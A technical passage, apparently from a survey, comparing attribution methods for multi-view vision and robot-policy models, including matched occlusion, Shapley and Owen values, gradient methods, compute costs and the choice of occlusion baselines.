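All these designs hide one region in one image. Matched occlusion instead hides the same part of the scene in every image that shows it. In the example, the cup's drop becomes 0.80 and the label's stays at 0.10. The threshold rises to 0.40, so the search keeps the cup and discards the label.

Without knowing which regions match, a search would have to try pairs. Two cameras with 49 first-level windows each have 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs, and six cameras have 15 times as many, or 36,015. Camera geometry avoids this. The user picks a box in three-dimensional space and calculates where its corners appear in each image. In a simple camera model, a point at (X, Y, Z), measured from the camera with Z as its distance along the viewing direction, appears at the pixel

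u = f · X/Z + c_x, v = f · Y/Z + c_y

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Filling in the area between the projected corners hides the box in that view.

The search can then divide space instead of images. An 80-centimetre cube around a robot's workspace splits into eight 40-centimetre cubes, and two more divisions produce 10-centimetre cubes. If one cube matters at each level, this takes 3 × 8 = 24 passes, however many cameras there are. Dividing space also removes the problem of window size. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a 10-centimetre cube is about 100 pixels wide from 20 centimetres away and 13 pixels wide from 1.5 metres, so the hidden area is automatically large in the wrist image and small in the scene image.

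A projected box also covers whatever lies in front of or behind it. Suppose an empty box lies between camera A and the cup. Filling in the box hides the cup from A, but the cup is still visible from camera B at the side, so the score falls by only 0.04. Only a box at the cup's position hides the cup from both cameras and produces the drop of 0.80. Matched occlusion can therefore locate evidence in depth when two cameras view the same table from different sides.

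Cameras on a car mostly face outwards, and their views overlap little. If an object appears in only one camera's image, perturbing any box along the line of sight to it produces the same drop in the model's score, whether the box contains the object or empty air. Dividing space into boxes would then waste passes on differences in depth that can't be resolved from the images, and a search over directions would be enough.

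Using geometry also requires the position and orientation of every camera, and for a wrist camera these change at each step. An error of a few centimetres may leave a strip of the cup visible in one image, which could be enough for the model to recognize the cup. Without depth measurements, a region in A could correspond to any point along a line in B, so the program would have to hide or test a whole strip.

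Object masks are simpler where they exist. A segmentation program, or the simulator in which the robot runs, outlines each object in each view, and hiding each object in turn takes one pass per object. But this method can attribute the output only to things that have a mask. If the model relies on the cup's shadow, the edge of the table or a reflection, the method will miss that unless the background is also treated as an object.

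Matched occlusion hides the cup in both images, so it does not show which camera the model relied on. Two more passes, each hiding the cup in only one image, provide the missing values needed to calculate the Shapley values in the table. However, these passes give the model contradictory views, with the cup in one image and a patch of filler where it should appear in the other. Part of a large drop may therefore come from the contradiction rather than from lost evidence. Matched occlusion avoids this problem because it keeps the two views consistent.

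### Shapley values over whole cameras

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when the players are whole cameras, since six cameras need only 2⁶ = 64 evaluations. *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2023) works through the calculation for three cameras that jointly reconstruct a person's pose. It uses the values as a training reward rather than an explanation, but the calculation is the same.

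The full set of combinations can matter when there are three or more cameras. Suppose a model needs any two of three cameras to calculate an object's position. Hiding one camera changes nothing because the other two are enough, and showing only one changes nothing because one is too few. Both tests give all three cameras a score of zero, and only the combinations in between show that each deserves a third of the credit.

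These evaluations don't all need a full forward pass. Many multi-view models process each image separately before combining the features, so a program can store the features of the untouched views and reuse them. Let b be the compute needed to process one image and h the compute needed to combine the views. With stored features, a test that hides a region in one of six images takes b + h instead of 6b + h. This reduces compute by a factor of 3.5 if b and h are equal, and by a factor approaching six as h becomes small relative to b.

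The saving is even larger for whole cameras, because each image has only two states, visible or hidden. The program processes 12 images and runs the combining part 64 times, while the direct approach processes 384 images. A model that averages six separate predictions does not need the 64 combinations, because each camera's Shapley value is a sixth of the change in its own prediction. Nothing can be reused in a model that mixes the images from its first layer onwards.

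The camera values can serve as the first level of a search. If a third camera showed the label, and the label's effect added to the cup's, the values would be 0.41 for A, 0.39 for B, 0.10 for the third camera and zero for the rest. The mid-range threshold is about 0.2, so the search would continue in A and B. It would still have to measure regions in several contexts, because ordinary occlusion inside A would again show a drop of only 0.04 for the cup.

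h-Shap would use 64 passes for the cameras and 64 more to reach a 14-pixel region inside one of them. But while it divides one image, it would hide the other five. If the model needs two views to place an object, h-Shap could find both cameras in the first game and nothing inside either of them.

### Grouping regions by camera or by object

Zhou and colleagues define Owen values for hierarchies of any depth, in which the coarsest groups are parts of one image, such as a car and its background. A set of cameras would add a level at the top. The Partition Explainer cuts every group in two, so separating six cameras takes up to three extra cuts. Each cut doubles the number of contexts, so isolating the traffic light could take 2 × (2¹¹ − 1) = 4,094 passes instead of 510.

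The grouping also determines which combinations the calculation leaves out. Owen values include or exclude each of the other groups as a whole, so a calculation grouped by camera never tests a region of A while only part of B is visible.

Suppose a robot's model scores the command to close its gripper at 0.9 if camera B shows the gripper and at least one camera shows the cup, and at 0.1 otherwise. The three relevant regions are the cup in camera A's image, and the cup and the gripper in camera B's.

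| Method | Cup in A | Cup in B | Gripper in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Owen values, grouped by camera | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Owen values, grouped by object | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When the regions are grouped by camera, the cup in A gets no credit. It is redundant when B is fully visible, and when B is fully hidden, the gripper is missing, so the score stays low anyway. The cup in A matters only when B shows the gripper but not the cup, and the calculation skips that combination. Grouping the two cup regions gives them equal credit, but it requires matching regions across views, as matched occlusion does. It also gives the gripper less credit than the Shapley value does, so neither grouping reproduces the ordinary Shapley values.

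### Attention maps on a six-camera detector

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested saliency maps on SpatialDETR, the six-camera detector described earlier, using the driving scenes of the nuScenes validation set. They compared three ways of reading the map from the model's cross-attention (using the last layer, the mean over all layers, or the maximum over all layers) with two methods that also use gradients, Grad-CAM and Gradient Rollout. They then replaced a growing percentage of the camera images' pixels with the image mean, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and reran the detector. A second test started with the lowest-ranked pixels.

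The measure was the nuScenes Detection Score, a rating of a detector's performance over the dataset. All five methods did better than random maps. Grad-CAM and the maximum over layers did best, followed by the mean over layers, while the last layer alone and Gradient Rollout did worse. The team's explanation is that each layer attends to a different part of an object, such as a pedestrian's legs or torso, so one layer shows only a fraction of what the detector uses.

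This is direct evidence from a multi-view model that the better maps identify pixels the detector needs, but it concerns whole scenes. The printed algorithms add together the maps for all confident detections, and their detection score also combines all objects. A method could therefore do well on this test and still be wrong about which pixels support a particular car.

For objects in the overlap between two cameras, Beemelmanns and colleagues also approximated each camera's contribution by the fraction of attention that fell on its image. But an even split does not show whether detection required both cameras or whether either would have been enough. The paper does not report the test that would distinguish these cases, which takes four forward passes: one with the object visible in both images, one for each image alone, and one with the object visible in neither.

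### Masking the same object in every view of a robot's task

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied matched occlusion to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take a written instruction along with camera images. In simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, they masked the object to be handled, the gripper, the robot or the background. When a model had several views, they masked the corresponding visible regions in each. They measured the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

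The results below are for π0.5, which receives one image from a scene camera and one from a wrist camera. Its success rate without masks averaged 86.6% over four groups of tasks. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for three kinds of filler.

| Masked region | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.45 | 45.85 | 29.15 |
| Gripper | 52.90 | 6.70 | 12.45 |
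| Whole robot | 56.25 | 14.45 | 18.60 |
| Robot without gripper | 6.95 | 4.85 | 2.50 |
| Background | not reported | 25.25 | 7.75 |

When hidden regions were filled with the background colour, π0.5 depended most on the target object, and nearly all the effect of hiding the robot came from hiding the gripper. Other policies behaved differently. For OpenVLA, hiding the whole robot caused a drop of 69.42 points, compared with 47.75 for hiding the target object.

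The filler would also change the path of a coarse-to-fine search. If the threshold were half the target object's drop, the gripper would pass with background colour (a drop of 52.90 against a threshold of 38.2) and fail with black (6.70 against 22.9).

One result from π0.5, a multi-view model, conflicts with an assumption behind pruning, that a large region has at least as much effect as any part inside it. In the LIBERO-Object tasks, covering only the gripper with background colour reduced the model's success rate from 95.6% to 3.2%, while covering the whole robot, including the gripper, reduced it only to 26.4%. A search would still have continued into the robot's parts, because covering the whole robot had a large effect. In the other three groups of tasks, covering the whole robot reduced success at least as much as covering the gripper alone.

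Shi and colleagues report no runs in which they hid the target object in only one view. Their results therefore show that π0.5 needs the object to be visible in at least one view, but not how well one camera's view can replace the other's. They also tested a fixed list of regions and did not subdivide any.

### How much each camera contributes

*Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) comes closer to a map over several cameras. It studies a robot with wide-angle wrist cameras and a head camera, and uses RISE-style random masks to estimate how much the predicted movement changes when part of one image is hidden. In the wrist images, the regions with the strongest effect were around the gripper, the object and their point of contact. When the effects were summed for each camera, the head camera's share of the total was about 0.10 to 0.14 in selected steps from three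 tasks.

Those shares measure the effect of hiding one local region while everything else stays visible, so redundancy can distort them. In the cup example, single occlusions would give camera A a share of 0.04/0.06, or 67%, but its Shapley share is 51%. The head camera's low share could mean that the policy uses it little, or that the wrist cameras show much of the same content. The study presents the maps and shares as a diagnostic aid, not a substitute for running the robot.

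A Shapley split between two cameras takes redundancy into account. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, calculated one for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with a main camera and a wrist camera. At eight fixed moments from four tasks, they changed the pattern of a tablecloth in the main image, in the wrist image, in both or in neither, and recorded the first five predicted movements. If Δ is the total change in these movements and φ_w is the wrist camera's Shapley contribution, then the wrist camera's share is

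⟨φ_w, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

This is the component of φ_w along Δ, divided by the length of Δ. The formula is needed because a movement is a list of numbers rather than a single target score.

The wrist camera's share averaged 85.0% at step 10 and 40.2% at step 50. The sample is small, and the figures describe the response to one change in appearance, not the policy's reliance on each camera in general. But they suggest that the balance between cameras can reverse within a task. A search that ranks the cameras only at the start could later discard the one that matters most. For two cameras, repeating the comparison takes only four passes per step.

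### Rerunning the task after removing an input

A change in the next movement may not affect whether the robot succeeds, because it can correct itself later. Kim and Park (2026) therefore used task success as the target score in *IMPACT-VLA*. They divided a successful run of OpenVLA-OFT into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one player. The inputs were the main image, the wrist image, the robot's readings of its own position, and the instruction. To test a combination of players, they replaced the inputs left out of it and reran the whole task from the same starting position. In their main experiment, they replaced those inputs with an average.

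Five phases give N = 20 players. The exact calculation would need 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million. Kim and Park instead drew L = 128 random orders, which takes L(N + 1) = 2,688 runs. Each run lasts up to 300 steps, with one forward pass every eight steps, so a single task may need around 100,000 passes. The resulting scores measure the importance of whole images, not of regions within them.

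To check the ranking, they removed the one to five highest-ranked players and measured how much success was lost. They also kept only those players and measured how much success returned. The table gives averages over 30 LIBERO tasks, and higher is better in both columns.

| Ranking | Success lost on removal | Success regained on insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Hiding one input at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
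| Change in the immediate movement | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Shapley values and single occlusions perform too similarly on removal to tell which is better. Shapley values do better on insertion, as one would expect if some inputs can replace each other. Hiding inputs one at a time finds those without which the task fails, but it is worse at finding a set that is enough by itself. Insertion scores are low for every method, however, so five players were rarely enough to complete a task.

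In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases at least once. In the spatial tasks, the wrist image mattered most early on. This fits the high share that Liu and colleagues measured at step 10 on the same type of policy, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

Kim and Park also found redundancy between phases. About 31% of the pairs of inputs from different phases had a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Among these pairs, the average contribution of the later input to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. The cup example shows the same pattern, since the region in A appears unimportant until the region in B is gone. But the analysis covers only pairs from different phases, so it does not measure how far the main image and the wrist image can replace each other at the same moment. The results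 also come from one policy in simulation, with a single successful run per task as the reference.

### Explaining each view with its own model

In *Explainable Deep Multi-View Methodology for HEDP Foam Quality Assessment*, Schneider, Tzdaka and colleagues (2023) avoided attributing a joint output to several images. Their networks use five microscope images of a foam sample, two of its top and bottom and three of its profile, to judge whether it is good enough for a physics experiment. The networks pool features from the views, which the team argues makes it impossible to tell what each view contributed.

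They therefore froze the network's trained feature extractor and trained a new classifier on top of it for each view. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain these one-view models. In one example, the areas LIME highlighted included cracks in the profile images. The best full network reached 84% accuracy on a test set of only 19 samples.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a one-view model cannot classify the foam correctly, because it never learned from the other images. They therefore claim only that the maps show which areas attract the model's attention, not which class each area supports. The most accurate network shares one feature extractor among similar views, but this makes the explanation of each view less specific.

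Another limitation is that the maps explain the one-view models, not the five-view model used for the decision. A crack visible in two images may be essential to both one-view models but redundant in the five-view model, and two faint marks that matter only in combination may not appear in either map. Direct attribution is possible despite pooling, because hiding a region in one image and running the complete network measures that region's effect on the joint output, wherever the features are mixed. LIME and SHAP require only inputs and outputs, so they could treat regions of all five images as parts of one input. Exact Shapley values for the five whole images would take 32 passes.

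## Gradient-based attribution and the cost of each method

Each extra region or camera adds forward passes to the searches described so far. The simplest gradient methods score every pixel of every image with one forward and one backward pass. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of hiding it.

### Slope and contribution

The simplest gradient map uses the slope of the target score with respect to each input value:

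∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Most such maps show the absolute value of the slope. According to Ancona and colleagues, a large absolute value means that a small change to the pixel is enough to alter the score, but it does not show whether the pixel counts for or against the output.

An input with a steep slope can still contribute little to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of an investor's capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second. But if the investor has put $10,000 into the first and $100 into the second, the first accounts for $10,500 of the capital and the second for only $1,000.

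Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, gives exactly these contributions for a linear model. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input is set to zero. It estimates the effect of occlusion by assuming that the slope stays constant as the input goes to zero.

Both methods require software that can compute gradients through the model, but the user doesn't have to choose a layer. They score single pixels, but the maps look speckled. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient maps vary much more between neighbouring pixels than occlusion maps do. Summing gradient times input over a region estimates the effect of hiding the whole region, which makes the result easier to compare with that of a region search.

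### Saturation and integrated gradients

The assumption of a constant slope fails when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give x no credit, even though setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

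Gradient times input can also overstate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit whose output stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. At an input of 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives 10.1.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve these problems. The method averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

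IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline, often a black image, to 1 at the actual input. In the first example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when x is set to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
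| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.1 |

Integrated gradients always match occlusion when there is only one variable, because the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′). With several variables the two can differ. Ancona and colleagues show that occluding a single value is also equivalent to averaging a slope, but along a path on which only that value changes, whereas integrated gradients use a path on which all the values change together.

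A program approximates the integral by computing the slope at m points. With five points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the first example gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. A user can detect this error by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if they differ too much. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

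A classifier's output probability also saturates when the model is nearly certain of its answer. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, the raw score from which the model calculates the probability. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It scales every pixel's gradient by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it brings the gradients of some features close to zero and not others. Many researchers explain the logit instead, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) does in its formulas, but this removes only the saturation in the last step.

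DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and carries these differences back to the pixels in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output. Ancona and colleagues found that its attributions are usually close to those of integrated gradients, but that they may not add up correctly when a network multiplies two signals. Transformers multiply signals in every attention layer, so DeepLIFT may be a poor shortcut for many multi-view models.

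### A path that follows the model's confidence

Integrated gradients can also pick up noise from flat parts of the path. Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, show this for a photograph of a ladybird. As the image brightens from black, the model soon becomes confident, and the gradients from the rest of the path mostly add noise. They observed the same plateau with logits. Their 2026 method, SIGMA, starts from the photograph and looks for its own path:

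1. Add a random pattern of positive and negative changes to the image, subtract the same pattern from a second copy, and run the model on both.
2. Use the difference between the two scores to estimate how to lower the model's confidence, and change the image slightly in that direction.
3. Compute the gradient at the new image. Rescale it so that its values add up to the drop in confidence during this step, and add it to the map.
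4. Repeat until the confidence falls below 1%. Average the maps from seven such paths.

Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Henry and colleagues compared SIGMA with integrated gradients, which they ran with 200 steps and a black baseline. The information curve in the table works like the insertion score, so higher is better.

| Images and model | Score | Integrated gradients | SIGMA |
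|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Information curve | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | Information curve | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Information curve | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Pointing game | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Baggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Information curve | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Baggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Pointing game | 0.23 | 0.58 |

SIGMA does better in most of these comparisons, but it shows no gain on the vision transformer, and on lung scans its highest point falls inside the radiologists' markings far less often. All the tests use single images.

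The rescaling in step 3 can also exaggerate small effects. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 5 and −4.9, and the confidence drops by 0.02. The gradients add up to 0.1, so SIGMA multiplies both by 0.2, giving scores of 1.0 and −0.98. Their total is correct, but each score is about fifty times the drop in magnitude.

SIGMA doesn't need a baseline image, but the end of its path serves the same purpose. Henry and colleagues report that people can still recognize the object in the final images, even though the model's confidence has collapsed. The map may therefore show which pixels make the model vulnerable to carefully chosen noise, rather than how its output would change if the object were hidden.

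### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works with features inside a convolutional network instead of pixels. Each channel k of a convolutional layer produces a feature map Aᵏ, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the target score y over the Z positions of its map:

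αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result shows where the network found patterns that, on average, raise the target score. An extended abstract from the same year, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), notes that the target can be any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption, so it could also be a robot's motor command.

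The user has to choose a layer and needs access to its features and gradients. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) follows the usual advice and uses the last convolutional layer, which represents complex patterns but preserves their positions. The resulting map is coarse. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a 7 by 7 grid of positions, 32 pixels apart, so enlarging the map to full size adds no detail.

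Averaging the gradient over a whole feature map also discards information about position. If a channel responds to both wheels of a car but only the left wheel affects the output, Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by the same weight and highlights both.

With several views, the user must decide whether to average the gradients within each view or over all views. If the output doesn't depend on camera B, the gradients for B are zero, and averaging within each view correctly leaves B's map blank. Averaging over all views would apply weights derived from camera A to B as well, so the map would show the cup in both images. This could reveal that B contains similar evidence, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the model used B.

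### One backward pass for all the views

A backward pass returns to every input that took part in the calculation, so it scores every region of every view at once and on a common scale. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Extending a Large View Synthesis Model for Multi-view Panoptic Segmentation*, use this to study a transformer that takes two photographs of a room and draws the room from a new viewpoint. The model represents each photograph as 256 patches and each patch as a list of d = 768 numbers. For a patch q of the drawn image, the score of patch i in view v is

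S_q(v, i) = (1/d) Σₖ |∂f_q/∂zₖ^(v,i)|

where z^(v,i) is the list of numbers for the source patch and f_q is the sum of all colour values in the drawn patch. One backward pass gives all 512 scores.

The maps highlighted the parts of both photographs that showed the same place as the drawn patch, and assigned more importance to the view that showed it better. The pattern stayed much the same when Ryu and colleagues replaced the photographs with coloured codes for the objects in them, which suggests that the model matches views by geometry as well as appearance.

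The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, although Ryu and colleagues say that it directly measures each source region's causal influence. They did not check their maps by hiding the highlighted regions. They also measure the gradient after an image encoder has mixed information between the patches of each photograph, so a patch's score can partly reflect content elsewhere in the same photograph.

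For a robot policy, a gradient method first has to reduce the action to one target score. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, do this for π0.5, the robot policy from the masking experiments described earlier. They average the actions that the model predicts for the next few moments into a vector u, and define

s = u · û

where û is u divided by its length and held constant during the backward pass. They then add up the gradient's magnitude over the pixels of the target object and divide by the total for the image.

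This target score misses changes in direction. Because û points the same way as u, s is the length of u. Suppose the average movement is 3 cm forward and 4 cm to the left, a length of 5 cm. If a small change in the image makes it 3.08 cm forward and 3.94 cm to the left, the arm turns slightly, but the length is still almost exactly 5 cm. A region that only changes the arm's direction therefore gets a score near zero. Using each component of the action as a separate target would avoid this, but would require one backward pass per component.

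Zhao and colleagues used the maps to test STAR, a method that carries information from earlier layers of a robot policy into its last ones. STAR raised the target object's share of the gradient in all five groups of simulated tasks. Consistent with this, hiding the object in a masking test changed the model's internal state in a late layer by 8.7% with STAR and 5.6% without it. In both cases, this was nearly twice the change from hiding an equal area elsewhere. Attention maps barely differed between the two versions, so they would not have revealed STAR's effect.

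The masking test supports the gradient maps only indirectly, because it measures an internal state rather than the final action. Zhao and colleagues define their score for a single image. Summing the gradient separately for the scene and wrist cameras would give each camera's share without another pass, but they don't report these shares.

### Gradients and redundant views

Shares of this kind can be as misleading as those from single occlusions. In the earlier example, a detector's confidence is 0.90 when cameras A and B both show a cup, 0.88 with A alone, 0.86 with B alone and 0.10 with neither. Let a and b stand for how visible the cup is in each image, from 0 (replaced by the baseline) to 1 (fully visible). The simplest function that fits all four values is

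f(a, b) = 0.10 + 0.78a + 0.76b − 0.74ab

With both cups fully visible, the slopes are 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B, the same as the drops from hiding one cup at a time. The plain gradient therefore underestimates both cups, as occlusion does. Integrated gradients give 0.41 and 0.39, the same as the Shapley values, because they also measure the slopes when both cups are faint.

A real network may behave differently between these four points. The table compares two other functions. The first, min(1, a + b), levels off once either view provides enough evidence, as in an example by Shrikumar and colleagues. The second takes the larger of a and b, as Su and colleagues' network does for each feature. The scores are for A and B, with a baseline of zero.

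| Method | min(1, a + b), a = b = 1 | max(a, b), a = 1, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Hiding one view | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Integrated gradients detect redundancy in the first case but not in the second. Under the maximum, A has a larger value than B at every point on the path, so B never affects the output and gets no credit, although it could replace A almost completely. If b rose from 0.9 to 1.1, all the credit would switch to B. When a network takes the maximum across views for each of thousands of features, both views will usually get credit, since each has the larger value for some features, but this split does not show whether one view would be enough.

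Integrated gradients can also fail to show that a model needs both views. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, they assign all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, consider the choice somewhat subjective. But if x₂ were a robot's second camera, its score of zero would be dangerous for someone deciding whether the robot can do without it, because removing that camera lowers the output from 1 to 0.

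### The cost in passes

The table below compares the computation needed by the gradient methods and the main methods from earlier sections for images of 224 by 224 pixels. One forward pass means running the complete model on all its views.

| Method | Finest unit | Passes, one view | Passes, six views | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 |
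| Integrated gradients, m steps | 1 pixel | m forward, m backward | m forward, m backward | 1 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | 32-pixel cell | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 |
| Fixed-window occlusion | 16-pixel window | 729 forward | 4,374 forward | 1 |
| RISE | 32-pixel cell | 4,000–8,000 forward | 24,000–48,000 forward | 1 |
| HiPe | 14-pixel window | 119–1,235 forward | 364–7,410 forward | 3 |
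| h-Shap | 14-pixel square | 64 forward | 128 forward | 4 (one view), 5 (six) |
| Greedy search, 50 regions per view | about 1,000 pixels | 2,550 forward | 90,300 forward | 50 (one view), 300 (six) |

The counts for methods that hide regions exclude the single pass on the unaltered images. HiPe's lower figures assume one small object and the same threshold for all views, and its upper figures assume no pruning. The h-Shap figures assume one relevant region and, with six views, a first round that tests whole cameras. The six-view counts are calculated, not measured.

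The compute needed for fixed-window occlusion grows faster with the number of views than the table shows. Going from one view to six requires six times as many forward passes, and each pass processes six images instead of one, so without stored features the model processes 36 times as many images. A gradient method still makes one forward and one backward pass, so it processes only six times as many.

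A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, because it uses the same weights in reverse order. It takes about twice as much if the software also computes the gradients of the weights, which only training needs. Integrated gradients with 50 steps therefore needs about as much computation as 100 to 150 forward passes. HiPe's best case needs about that much for one view and more than twice as much for six. With 300 steps, integrated gradients needs the equivalent of 600 to 900 forward passes, more than HiPe would need for a typical photograph. The simpler gradient methods need much less computation than either, and in Cooper and colleagues' timings Grad-CAM was about 30 times as fast as HiPe.

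When a user wants to explain many outputs, a gradient method needs one backward pass for each target score, and integrated gradients needs m. Fixed-window occlusion and RISE can reuse the same forward passes for every target, but HiPe and greedy search need a new search for each one. In Ryu and colleagues' model, explaining all 256 patches of the drawn image would take 256 backward passes, while hiding each of the 512 source patches once would take 512 forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the two approaches take the same amount.

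### Batching, memory and restricted access

Waiting time depends on both the number of passes and how many can run at once. A graphics card can process many inputs together if they are all fixed in advance, as they are for occlusion windows, random masks and the points of integrated gradients. HiPe can batch its windows only within each level. Greedy search has 50 rounds even for one view, and the later rounds contain too few tests to use a large card fully. SIGMA must also finish each step before starting the next, although its seven paths can run in parallel.

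Backward passes need more memory than forward passes. During an ordinary forward pass, the program can discard most of a layer's results once the next layers have used them. A backward pass reuses many of these results, so the program has to keep them for every layer and view. For a network with 49 layers of equal size, this could mean storing 49 sets of results instead of one or two. A common remedy is to store only every seventh set and recompute the others in groups of seven when the backward pass reaches them. This reduces the peak to about 14 sets but requires roughly one additional forward pass.

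The problem is worse for robot policies such as π0.5, which refine an action over several steps, because the backward pass has to go through every step. With integrated gradients, processing all m points at once also multiplies the memory by m. Processing them in small batches and adding up the results saves memory but takes longer.

None of the gradient methods work on a model that returns only its outputs, such as one behind a commercial interface. They can also be unusable on a car or robot whose software supports only forward passes. A developer might compute gradients on the original training version instead, but compressing the model for the onboard hardware may have changed its behaviour. Occlusion and HiPe can test the version in use, as long as it returns a numerical score.

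A gradient can be estimated from outputs alone, but changing one input value at a time takes 150,528 forward passes for a single colour image. The random patterns in SIGMA's first step need only two passes per estimate, but each estimate has the same size at every pixel and differs only in sign. A single estimate therefore cannot rank the pixels, and averaging away the noise could take about as many patterns as there are pixels. Patterns made of larger regions would reduce this number, but the method would then resemble RISE.

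Some target scores have no useful gradient even when the whole model is accessible. For example, a detector may delete overlapping boxes or discard those below a fixed confidence, so the count of detected cars changes in jumps and its gradient is zero between them. Kim and Park's target score was whether a robot completed its task, which depends on a physics simulator as well as the model. Ordinary simulators don't provide gradients, but hiding an input and rerunning the task still shows whether the robot completes it.

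## What to put in place of a hidden region

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels and needs a value at every position, so a region can't be deleted from an image the way a word can be deleted from a sentence. Ancona and colleagues note that truly testing a network without some feature would require retraining it without that feature. Occlusion instead fills the region with a baseline. Nothing in the input marks the baseline as a placeholder, so a black rectangle could represent either missing pixels or a real object, such as a switched-off television.

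The drop f(x) − f(x′) combines the effect of losing the original content with the effect of adding the filler. An ideal filler would remove all the evidence in the region and add none of its own. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), researchers have not agreed on the best way to erase image information.

### Objects that match the baseline

Filling an already black region with black changes nothing, so the drop is zero no matter how much the model's output depends on that region. Integrated gradients with a black baseline fail in the same way, because they multiply each pixel's average slope by its difference from the baseline.

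Suppose a photograph shows a black cat against a light wall. Let u be the brightness of the cat and b the brightness of the wall, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the target score be the contrast f = b − u. With u = 0 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.8. Because this model is linear, occlusion and integrated gradients give the same attributions:

| Baseline | Cat | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0.8 |
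| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| White (1) | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Each row adds up to 0.8, so checking the total cannot reveal that the black baseline has assigned all the credit to the wall. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients with a black baseline left out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried giving each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. This avoids the problem, but the resulting baseline still contains much of the original image's information.

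The colour of a "zero" baseline depends on how the pixel values are scaled, so it is not always black. Cooper and colleagues standardize their images first, so zero is the mean colour of the dataset. In Ancona and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, pixel values run from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so zero is mid-grey. For one image of the digit 0, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle. With a baseline of −1, that space would have received a score of zero.

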